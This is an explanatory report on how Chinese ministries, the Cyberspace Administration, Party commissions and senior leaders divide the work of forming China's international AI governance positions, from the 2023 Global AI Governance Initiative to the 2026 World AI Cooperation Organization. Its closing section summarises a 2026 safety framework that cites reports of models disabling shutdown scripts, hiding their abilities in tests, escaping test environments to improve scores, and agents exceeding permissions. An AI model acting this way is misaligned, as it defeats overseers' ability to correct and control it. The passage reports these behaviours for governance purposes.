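# Which Chinese agencies shape China's positions on international AI governance

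## How does China make policy that crosses ministries?

International AI governance is the loose collection of declarations, technical standards, organisations and government talks through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. China takes an active part in it. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2026 governments signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Diplomats, an internet regulator, science and industry officials, economic planners and the city of Shanghai each control part of the work of forming China's positions. They work within the Party-state, China's combined system of Communist Party and government bodies, in which the Party bodies rank higher.

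Chinese officials warn about AI escaping human control while the government pushes AI into as much of the economy as it can. Foreign observers often notice this mismatch, and one common explanation is that different agencies want different things. Whether that explains it depends mainly on which bodies can give orders to which, and who decides when they disagree.

The main bodies are:

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) conducts China's AI diplomacy.
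- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the lead author of the country's binding AI rules.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy and oversees many technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) sets science strategy and funds research.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and, since 2023, has reportedly coordinated AI policy across ministries.
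- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade talks and export controls.
- The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities.
- The city of Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference (WAIC) every July and is home to the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

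Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, both from mid-2026, describe roughly this division of labour among the national agencies. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that outsiders see little of the turf wars and that parts of this picture are informed speculation. Although the formal rules are public, there is little public information about how officials use them.

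### Ministries and Party commissions

Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and the vice premiers divide supervision of its ministries. Above the ministries, the Party runs central commissions of senior leaders, each of which sets policy across ministries in one field, such as cyberspace, science or foreign affairs. *Xi's Control Room*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes these commissions as "political supra-ministries" with authority over both Party and state administrations.

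Most of these commissions grew out of "leading small groups", committees that the leadership convenes to coordinate work on one problem. Xi Jinping set up such a group for cyberspace in 2014 and turned it into a commission in 2018. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* describes the upgrade as substantive because it brought resources and power that might revive stalled policies.

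The members of a commission have other jobs, so they rely heavily on its office, the permanent staff who prepare papers and follow up on decisions. In two fields that matter for AI, an existing agency serves as the commission's office.

The CAC is both a government regulator and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its website carries the commission office's name. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the CAC since 2018, directs both and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This gives the CAC an advantage that no other AI regulator in China quite has, because an MIIT official who receives a draft from it is dealing with both a fellow regulator and the staff of a commission that outranks MIIT.

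MOST took on a similar dual role in March 2023. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated in full by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), created the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to *The Technocracy* (2025), the whole of a slimmed-down MOST became the commission's executive office. People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023) ("Restructuring the Ministry of Science and Technology") lists MOST as still part of the State Council, with basic research, national laboratories and international scientific cooperation among the duties it kept. In the reform, MOST came closer to the top leadership but lost much of its influence over industry, because MIIT took over its planning role for high-tech industry and its supervision of science parks.

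### Equal rank and joint signature

Every Chinese public body has an administrative rank. The ministries, the NDRC and the CAC all hold ministerial rank, and so does Shanghai, which has the status of a province. A body can instruct those below it in its own chain of command, but not those of equal rank.

China's regulations on official documents, in force since July 2012, reflect the rule. The Chinese text is hosted by CECC, a US government commission on China, as *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*. It provides one type of document, the notice, for telling subordinates to carry something out. Bodies that are not subordinate to each other use the letter to consult, ask and answer questions, or request an approval. MIIT can therefore send the CAC a letter, but it has no type of document for giving the CAC an order.

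A ministry also cannot command Shanghai on its own authority. Under the same regulations, a department may not issue directives to a lower-level government unless the higher-level government has approved the specific matter. The ministry can write to the matching department in the city, but that department also answers to Shanghai's own leaders.

When a subject falls within several agencies' remits, the regulations forbid any of them to issue a document to lower levels until they all agree. If one does so anyway, the body above it must order it to correct or withdraw the text. The agencies usually issue the document jointly. In outline, a lead agency drafts the text and must consult every department whose remit it touches. The lead agency's general office checks that those departments were consulted and agreed. The head of each co-signing body then countersigns (drawing a circle on the circulated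 draft counts as consent). The finished document bears the lead agency's serial number and the date of the last signature.

Any co-signer can delay a document by not signing it. A lead agency that wants to publish this year therefore has an incentive to find wording everyone can accept, and broad wording is easier to accept than precise wording. That last point is an inference from the procedure, but an early AI plan is consistent with it. In May 2016 the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC jointly issued a three-year plan for the AI industry. Calero, who compared five Chinese AI governance documents for CSET, found that the plan announced several ambitious projects without specifying who was directly responsible for any of them. This is thin evidence, because the State Council's 2017 AI plan was just as vague about who would do what, and it needed no joint signature. The CAC's 2023 rules on generative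 AI assigned work to named types of department, including education and public security, so joint responsibility does not always produce vagueness.

The 2012 regulations leave foreign-affairs documents to the rules of the foreign-affairs authorities, and formal legislation and regulations to separate procedures. Domestic practice is therefore the only basis for guessing how many agencies must clear a position paper for the United Nations, and in what order.

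If agencies of equal rank cannot agree, they have to refer the question to someone who outranks them. The State Council can also issue an important policy itself, which binds all its ministries at once. According to Sheehan, it did this for the big AI development plans in 2017 and 2025. The 2025 plan, AI Plus, is a programme to spread AI through the economy. Almost all the AI regulations came from the level below, where agencies need each other's consent.

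### The leaders above the agencies

The rank of an office and the personal rank of the official who holds it both matter. The Politburo has about two dozen members, and its Standing Committee, the highest decision-making body, has seven. Most ministers are not Politburo members. A leader who is can summon several ministers and settle disagreements they could not resolve by letter.

Each of the State Council's vice premiers has a portfolio, a set of policy fields and the ministries that work on them. The vice premier supervises those ministries and is the natural person to resolve disputes between them. A dispute between ministries in different portfolios needs either an agreement between the two vice premiers or a decision by the premier.

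Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, ranks sixth on the Standing Committee. His portfolio covers economic planning, public finance and science, so it includes the NDRC and MOST. Sheehan also names Ding as chair of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding was still a Standing Committee member and vice premier on 21 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026).

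He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees finance and domestic commerce and leads trade negotiations with the United States. Ding formally oversees the NDRC, but He Lifeng used to run it, and Sheehan describes its current head, Zheng Shanjie, as He Lifeng's protégé. He Lifeng therefore probably has more influence there than his formal portfolio suggests. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses integration of sci-tech and industrial innovation* (2026) shows that He Lifeng was in office in early November, when he urged more financial support for AI and computing networks.

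Zhang Guoqing, also a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees industry and state-owned firms, and therefore MIIT. On 7 December 2026 the Party also made him its secretary in Shanghai, about two weeks after investigators opened a case against the previous secretary, Chen Jining. AsiaOne's republished Reuters report, *China taps vice premier to lead Shanghai after shock purge* (2026), confirms that Zhang remains vice premier. He is now responsible for both MIIT and the city that hosts WAIC and WAICO. It is too early to see any effect on AI policy.

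Cai Qi is outside the State Council. He ranks fifth on the Standing Committee and is in effect Xi's chief of staff. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official meets PCC delegation* (2026) still placed him on the Committee on 25 November. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* reported, citing three official sources, that Xi had made Cai chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission the year before. The Party had not announced the appointment, and Cai would continue to report to Xi. Sheehan and Asia Society both now treat Cai as the leader above the CAC.

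When Wang Yi, a Politburo member, became foreign minister again in July 2023, he was already directing the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The ministry and the commission's office remained separate organisations even though he led both, unlike the CAC and its commission's office.

These lines of authority meet only very near the top. The CAC's runs through Cai to Xi, MIIT's through Zhang to the premier, and MOST's through Ding. Cai's cyberspace commission can bind MIIT on a cyberspace question, and Ding's science commission can bind it on a scientific one, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is both. If the two commissions disagreed about it, only the Standing Committee or Xi could overrule them. This account is based on the organisation chart, which can mislead because, as Sheehan notes, some of the lines represent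 control that exists only on paper, while others represent real control that is not formally documented.

Asia Society calls the arrangement "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi prefers balancing senior leaders' portfolios to giving any one of them the whole AI agenda. According to China Data Lab's *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy*, cross-agency groups in other policy fields get more new policy through when their leader ranks high in the Party, and less when many agencies compete. AI has both very senior leaders and many competing agencies, so the two effects would probably work in opposite directions.

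Officials acknowledge some difficulty in coordinating across departments. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article on governing the online environment in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (2026) wrote that the most prominent problems often involve several departments and require them to coordinate more closely. Zhuang included large models and AI agents among the things to govern. The article proposed shared information, joint assessment and joint enforcement, which are roughly the measures one would expect for bodies that cannot give each other orders.

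### One word for safety and security

The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, which in English usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, and security, which usually concerns attackers and threats to the state. It also covers political security, the protection of Party rule. Translators have to choose one English word or the other, which can hide the breadth of the original. TC260, the national standards committee that works under CAC guidance, is called a "cybersecurity" committee in English, but it co-wrote an AI "Safety" Governance Framework. Both Chinese names contain *anquan*. Sheehan uses both English words for TC260's new working group on AI, writing "Safety/Security".

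Each agency interprets *anquan* according to its own mandate. For most of the time that the CAC has regulated algorithms, its main concern was "content security", the risk that AI would produce or spread material that undermines the state's controls on online speech. The Ministry of Public Security ordinarily uses the term to mean protecting networks against crime and intrusion. When He Lifeng called in November for a balance between development and security (*anquan*), a stock phrase, he was discussing finance and orderly investment in infrastructure. The second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025, uses the term much more broadly. It covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways its developers and operators cannot stop or correct.

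So agencies can all sign off on a sentence in favour of AI *anquan* while having different dangers in mind. It is unknown whether drafters exploit this on purpose. Foreign readers can learn more from the words around the term. "Content *anquan*" and "national *anquan*" are fairly specific, and a list of named risks is more specific still. A communiqué that uses *anquan* alone commits China to very little, and an English version that says "AI safety" may suggest an agreement about frontier risks that the Chinese text does not contain.

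### China's main international AI documents, 2022–2026

- November 2022: Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence
- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative
- July 2024: UN General Assembly resolution on Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence
- July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework
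- September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All
- July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan
- September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0
- September 2025: AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative
- July 2026: Founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization

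## What does the Foreign Ministry control, and what does it lack?

The MFA takes China's AI proposals to other governments, mainly through its Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. According to Sheehan, the department coordinates AI policy across the ministry. Sun's coordinator title applies only within the MFA and gives Sun no authority over the CAC or MIIT. The NDRC reportedly has the separate job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

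Sun's title of coordinator seems fairly new. When he co-chaired talks with Britain in May 2025, the Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave only his departmental post. By July 2026, when he took reporters' questions before WAIC, the ministry was introducing him as coordinator.

### How AI came to the arms controllers

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its arms control department handles arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and global and regional security. The department develops policy on these subjects, organises treaty negotiations and guides China's embassies. That description does not mention AI, but AI is one of eight headings under which the department publishes China's positions, alongside nuclear issues, outer space and information security.

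The ministry's description does not explain how AI became part of its work, but the sequence of events suggests that it came in through talks on weapons. In September 2020 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, spoke about new technologies at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (*中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, 2020, hosted by the UN). Li grouped AI with cyber, space and biological technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He called for "preventive arms control diplomacy", in which scientists would first assess the military uses of a technology and governments would then explore negotiating rules. He also wanted export controls that apply to all countries without discrimination, condemned "technological decoupling", and asked that developing countries share equally in scientific progress.

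In December 2021 the ministry set out its views on military AI in a *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). A second paper, in November 2022, covered the ethics of AI in general, but Li submitted it to a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and foreign ministries suddenly needed an AI policy. The Department of Arms Control already had two position papers and some years of experience, so it was probably the natural office to take on the subject.

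Sun handles AI alongside older issues. At one meeting in August 2023, he and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, discussed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, outer space, cybersecurity and AI. In 2026 he addressed the treaty's review conference in May, the WAIC press conference in July, an AI meeting in Xi'an in August and the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

Officials with this background are used to asking who might misuse a technology and whether a proposed control would be a pretext for denying it to rivals. They also know the bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) used similar language about AI in October 2024. Its statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, described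 developing countries as wanting to develop AI on equal terms and use it peacefully. The ministry seems to have fitted AI into this familiar pattern, in which poorer countries get access and help while everyone promises restraint. This is an interpretation, because no Chinese official spells it out in the documents cited here.

An arms-control framework suits some AI questions poorly. Asia Society doubts that one could work for a US–China agreement on testing and releasing frontier models, because the commercial interests are so large. Arms-control officials also have little experience judging the quality of companies' safety tests.

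The department's location is only a partial guide to its work, however. It began with weapons but now handles AI in general for the ministry, and much of what it promotes is economic. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the department's own page, lists seven texts from 2022 to 2025, only one of which is specifically about military AI. The others cover ethics, governance, capacity-building (help to developing countries with AI infrastructure, skills and data) and the export of the AI Plus programme.

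### Who wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative?

The 2022 ethics paper was mostly conventional. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, found its language on algorithmic fairness indistinguishable from what an American organisation might write. Huang also noted its call for regulation suited to each country's "national conditions" and its opposition to the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, both of which became central to China's diplomacy. The second was by then clearly aimed at US controls on advanced chips.

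Both points reappear in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the document that Chinese diplomats still cite as the basis of their position. Under its terms:

- All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.
- Countries supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply.
- No one should form exclusive groups to hold back others' AI, or disrupt the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures".
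- Governments should promote testing based on levels of risk, and developers should keep AI under human control.
- Major powers should be prudent in developing and using military AI.
- Countries should discuss, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative has no deadlines or reporting duties, and it does not define the levels of risk.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson summarised it that day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the text the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) relayed a South China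 Morning Post report that also named the CAC as the publisher. The Foreign Ministry's English version is dated 20 October. A week later, a Commerce Ministry website reposted the CAC's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), crediting the CAC's site as its source.

Two agencies published the Initiative, but none of these publications lists its drafters. The CAC may have led the drafting, since it released the text promptly, but agencies also publish texts they did not write, as the Commerce Ministry did nine days later.

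The text's passages on sovereignty and exclusive groups follow the MFA's 2022 paper and its ambassadors' speeches at the UN. The passages on testing, traceability and "tiered and category-based management" read more like the work of a domestic regulator. Sheehan adds that principles written earlier by MOST's expert committees influenced the language. It is not known who drafted the text, but most likely several agencies contributed to it and cleared it, as China's rules on official documents would require for a domestic policy that fell within more than one agency's remit.

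The agencies also shared the work of presenting the Initiative abroad. On 24 November 2023, an association under the MFA's direction invited Chinese and foreign reporters to a briefing on it. The speakers came from the CAC and MIIT, according to *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Gao Lin, the CAC official, asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. One might expect that argument from an industry ministry, but it came from a security regulator at a briefing arranged through the MFA. The article suggests that promoting China's position abroad had become a performance target for all three agencies.

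Meanwhile, China's diplomats took the text to New York. The UN General Assembly (2023) circulated it under five agenda items, including sustainable development, information security, biological weapons and cybercrime. Other governments could therefore discuss it as a development or security issue.

### The 2024 resolution and the capacity-building plan

The ministry's clearest success came on 1 July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote. China had proposed the text and, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), held four rounds of consultations on it with member states. China's OPCW delegation later reported 143 co-sponsors.

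According to the American Society of International Law, the resolution promotes shared knowledge, funding and assistance to close the "AI divide", and calls for a fair business environment. It leaves out military uses, which probably made it easier to attract so many sponsors. The full Assembly considered it directly, under an agenda item on economic and social conferences, without involving the disarmament committee.

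The United States had led its own AI resolution less than four months earlier, with more emphasis on human rights. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) read the Chinese resolution as a defensive move by a government afraid of isolation. The United States still supported it. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, used the occasion both to gather support for helping poorer countries and to complain about restrictions on China. He thanked the Americans for their positive role, then strongly criticised a proposed US rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*).

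The sponsor list is good evidence that the theme is popular, but weaker evidence of support for China's wider position, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and governments lose little by sponsoring one.

In September 2024 China and Zambia co-hosted a high-level meeting at the UN, where China presented its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. The plan's five "visions" and ten actions cover infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data, and safety and governance. The ministry can deliver small parts of the plan through bodies where it already represents China. China's OPCW delegation announced one example in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第108届执理会议题8“新兴技术”下的发言*, a four-day course in Shanghai in June 2025 on using AI to help carry out the chemical weapons treaty. The course was organised with the OPCW's secretariat and planned as the organisation's first on AI capacity-building.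 For computing centres and industrial projects, the ministry depends on other agencies, local governments and companies, which have the money and engineers.

### The UN as the main channel

By 2026 the UN had two AI bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an International Scientific Panel on AI. In a speech in Xi'an on 21 August 2026, Sun welcomed both as platforms for building consensus and called for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits" (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026, translated by Fudan University). The Xi'an meeting was a event on AI and human development, separate from the Global Dialogue, although the translation also calls it a "United Nations Dialogue".

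Sun promised the Global Dialogue political support but proposed nothing specific for it to decide. This is consistent with China's earlier endorsement of a UN institution for AI, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek note did not describe the institution's mandate or functions. On their reading, China's ambassadors wanted a place for inclusive discussion, with UN rules flexible enough for each country to regulate in its own way. China has not proposed a strong UN regulator able to inspect Chinese laboratories.

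The UN suits China partly because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, while the United States and its allies run the G7 process on AI, from which China is absent. Developing countries' support helps China resist rules written by a smaller group, and may also open markets to Chinese technology. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think foreign observers underrate fear as a motive. US, Japanese and Dutch export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese officials worry that AI rules will become another means of containment. Between 2023 and 2024 China led three joint statements on AI even at the UN Human Rights Council, where other governments often criticise it. The statements concerned people with disabilities, children and women.

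All this is national policy endorsed by Xi, so it does not show that the MFA is pursuing its own agenda. But the ministry has an institutional reason to favour it, because UN work needs diplomats and the MFA becomes more central as more AI governance happens there. The MFA has also presented WAICO, China's own newly founded organisation, as compatible with UN leadership. In Xi'an, Sun listed it alongside the General Assembly resolution among China's contributions.

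Sun also discussed safety in the speech, repeating Xi's demand that AI remain under human control and noting that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. As evidence of China's own efforts, Sun cited domestic work: the CAC's generative AI rules, TC260's safety framework and research towards an AI law. Sun urged other countries to "strengthen the safety baseline" but did not suggest which tests to run or which capabilities should trigger a response. The speech also did not explain what China does about a dangerous model, so that information would have to come from another agency.

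### Rank, money and expertise

Asia Society judges that the MFA can represent China and frame broad principles, but lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI, including the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the police and the armed forces.

The MFA formally has the same rank as MIIT and the NDRC, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi's seat on the Politburo gives him more personal influence than most ministers have. Sun, however, is a department head and ranks well below a minister. He can invite other agencies to a negotiation and ask them for material, but if one refuses, he needs someone senior to intervene. It is not publicly known whether Wang has ever done so in a dispute over AI.

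Sun, an arms control official, co-chaired the May 2025 talks with Britain for China, accompanied by officials from the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC. The British co-chair, Chris Jones, ran the Foreign Office's international science and technology department. The two governments agreed to stay in touch on global governance and to help developing countries build capacity, but the ministry's readout does not record any agreement on testing models. Sun's department does not lead every such meeting. In *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Geopolitechs notes that the MFA's North American department led the Chinese side in the 2024 talks with the United States.

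Asia Society gives no figures to support the claim about money, so it is hard to test, but it is plausible because the capacity-building plan promises things a foreign ministry does not own. The lack of technical staff is easier to believe, since Asia Society describes the ministry as heavily dependent on outside experts and think tanks, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's founding dean is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, and its honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes both as policy entrepreneurs with government ties who helped create CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions.

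Other experts help explain and defend the ministry's positions. A week after Li submitted the 2022 ethics paper, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a newspaper article about it, *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022). Foreign officials already knew Zeng from his work on the expert group behind UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and he later joined the UN's advisory body on AI.

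According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, Chinese government bodies generally draw on outside experts by commissioning research reports from universities and inviting comments on drafts, and prominent scholars sometimes send them recommendations directly. They also find that outside experts meet foreign colleagues more often than officials do, which they think helps explain why Chinese and international ideas about AI rules overlap. It is rarely possible to trace a sentence in an MFA document to one of these advisers.

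The advisers also work for more than one agency. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance that MOST set up in 2019, so the MFA and MOST can draw on the same person. An MFA paper is therefore hard to read as the view of the MFA alone, because an idea in it may have come from a scholar who had already proposed it to MOST.

### Who speaks about military AI?

Diplomats make most of China's statements abroad about military AI. The disarmament ambassador, now Shen Jian, speaks at UN meetings in Geneva, and the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control leads delegations elsewhere. The Ministry of National Defence comments mainly through its spokesmen at home. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, rather than to the defence ministry.

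At UN exchanges on 15 June 2026, Shen called military AI an irreversible trend and asked for prudence, respect for humanitarian principles and a framework open to all states. Shen also said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. These remarks come from a summary published by Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

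Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, had taken similar positions on 11 March 2026 when asked about the US military's use of AI. He wanted people in charge of military AI and the UN at the centre of its governance, and he opposed using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance. But his tone was much sharper, and he warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control and even a catastrophe like the one in the film *The Terminator*.

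Jiang's answer differs slightly between English and Chinese. In English, he demands that all relevant weapon systems be under human control, which is almost exactly the diplomats' wording. The Chinese version contains only the looser principle that humans should direct military uses of AI. A translator may have added a familiar phrase, so this is weak evidence of a disagreement between the ministries. Still, the more specific commitment appeared only in the version for foreign readers.

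Even the stronger formula is vague. Neither Shen nor Jiang specified which weapon systems are "relevant", or whether human control means approving each strike, supervising a system that picks its own targets, or only being able to switch it off.

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the MFA's Department of Arms Control, has been more direct than either of them about China's own plans. He led China's delegation to a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li promised that China would avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. He also said that China would "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, in line with its security needs and those of its military. The ministry is evidently not asking the armed forces to limit their adoption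 of AI.

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed its declaration, but China and the United States did not. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, attributed China's refusal to vague wording, a suspicion that the rules would lock in Western advantages, and a wish to keep room for its own military research. The MFA might have raised the first two reasons by itself, but the third is a military interest. Jin's explanation is not official. China also had little reason to accept limits that the United States did not accept.

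Asia Society finds that the MFA has no authority to make the military comply with what it negotiates. The Central Military Commission has its own science and technology commission, whose local teams look for useful commercial inventions and pass their assessments upwards without going through the diplomats. Qiao-Franco and van Beek connect China's statements on weapons to its wider complaints about US sanctions and the blacklisting of Chinese AI firms, which suggests that the diplomats have their own concerns in these talks besides speaking for the armed forces. Neither study documents how the MFA clears a statement on weapons with the military, or whether officers can strike out a sentence. The two ministries use similar wording, which makes some form of clearance likely, but both could also be copying phrases from Xi.

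## How did the internet regulator's concerns enter China's diplomacy?

Two of the three examples of Chinese AI safety work that Sun Xiaobo gave in Xi'an, the generative AI rules and TC260's framework, came from the CAC and its standards committee. The CAC began regulating AI to control what people in China see online. It later took up cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control, mostly since 2024 and so far mainly in non-binding documents.

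The State Council created the CAC's predecessor in 2011 to manage online content. The agency has since gained powers over personal data, network security and algorithms, but its ties to the Party's cyberspace commission and Propaganda Department keep content near the centre of its work.

The CAC's first big set of AI rules mixed political and consumer concerns. In August 2021 it published thirty draft rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what appears in a news app or video feed. One required companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Others required them to explain and remedy cases where an algorithm had harmed a user's interests. Sheehan (2022) pointed out in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* that European regulators had long debated this idea.

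### What a chatbot needs before release

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, from July 2023. According to Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, they require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines social stability. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without having to comply with them.

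For a typical chatbot, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The provider carries out a security assessment, checking its training data and testing the model's answers.
2. It files its algorithm with the central CAC.
3. It files the service with the CAC's provincial office, along with the assessment.
4. Officials review the material and can question the model themselves.
5. Once the filing goes through, the provider can launch the service, and must label what the model generates.

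Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call steps 2 and 3 a "dual filing" requirement. A product with no generative functions needs only the algorithm filing.

TC260 set the pass marks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024 that lists 31 risks. Breaches of core socialist values come first, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set it should answer. Some questions in the second set are about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions.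 A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

By the end of August 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,112 generative AI services, according to Zhejiang Daily's *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* (2026). Another 731 apps or features had gone through registration, a lighter procedure for products built on a model that someone has already filed. The authorities have also run campaigns against AI data poisoning, missing labels and companies that skipped these steps.

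This gives the CAC more practice than most regulators in checking AI products before release. But the tests mostly measure what a model writes, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

### From content to cyberattacks and agents

The wider risks appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The first version already had a diplomatic purpose. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives the document's aims as implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative and building consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. The Initiative, which the CAC had helped to publish, therefore became the official reason for a domestic document that diplomats could cite abroad.

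Version 1.0 sorted risks into two groups. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain, come from the technology itself, while application risks, such as deepfakes and help with weapons, come from its use. Version 1.0 already included the risk of AI escaping human control, but only as a remote possibility.

Version 2.0, in September 2025, added a third group for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy use. It also introduced a way of grading risks, described in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. An assessor looks at where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, then rates the risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The scheme is fairly general, and its drafters expected each sector's regulators to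 adapt it. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 covers catastrophic risk in much more depth than before. It proposes keeping sensitive material about weapons of mass destruction out of training data, so that terrorists can't learn about them from AI. For loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify, but it offers only a weak remedy for them, calling for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

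CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, which works under the CAC, organised the work on version 2.0, according to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT's role may help explain why cyber misuse features so heavily in the framework, though researchers, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed.

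Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. This time the CAC's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre among the drafters, but not CNCERT. Version 3.0 has a separate risk category for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and a long appendix on managing them. The listed dangers include agents that exceed their permissions, pursue a hijacked goal or act on memory an attacker has tampered with.

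Loss of control has become a much more central concern. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing it one of five governing principles. A box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The preface describes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself and raises the question of whether its development could outrun human foresight and control. Another passage considers agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

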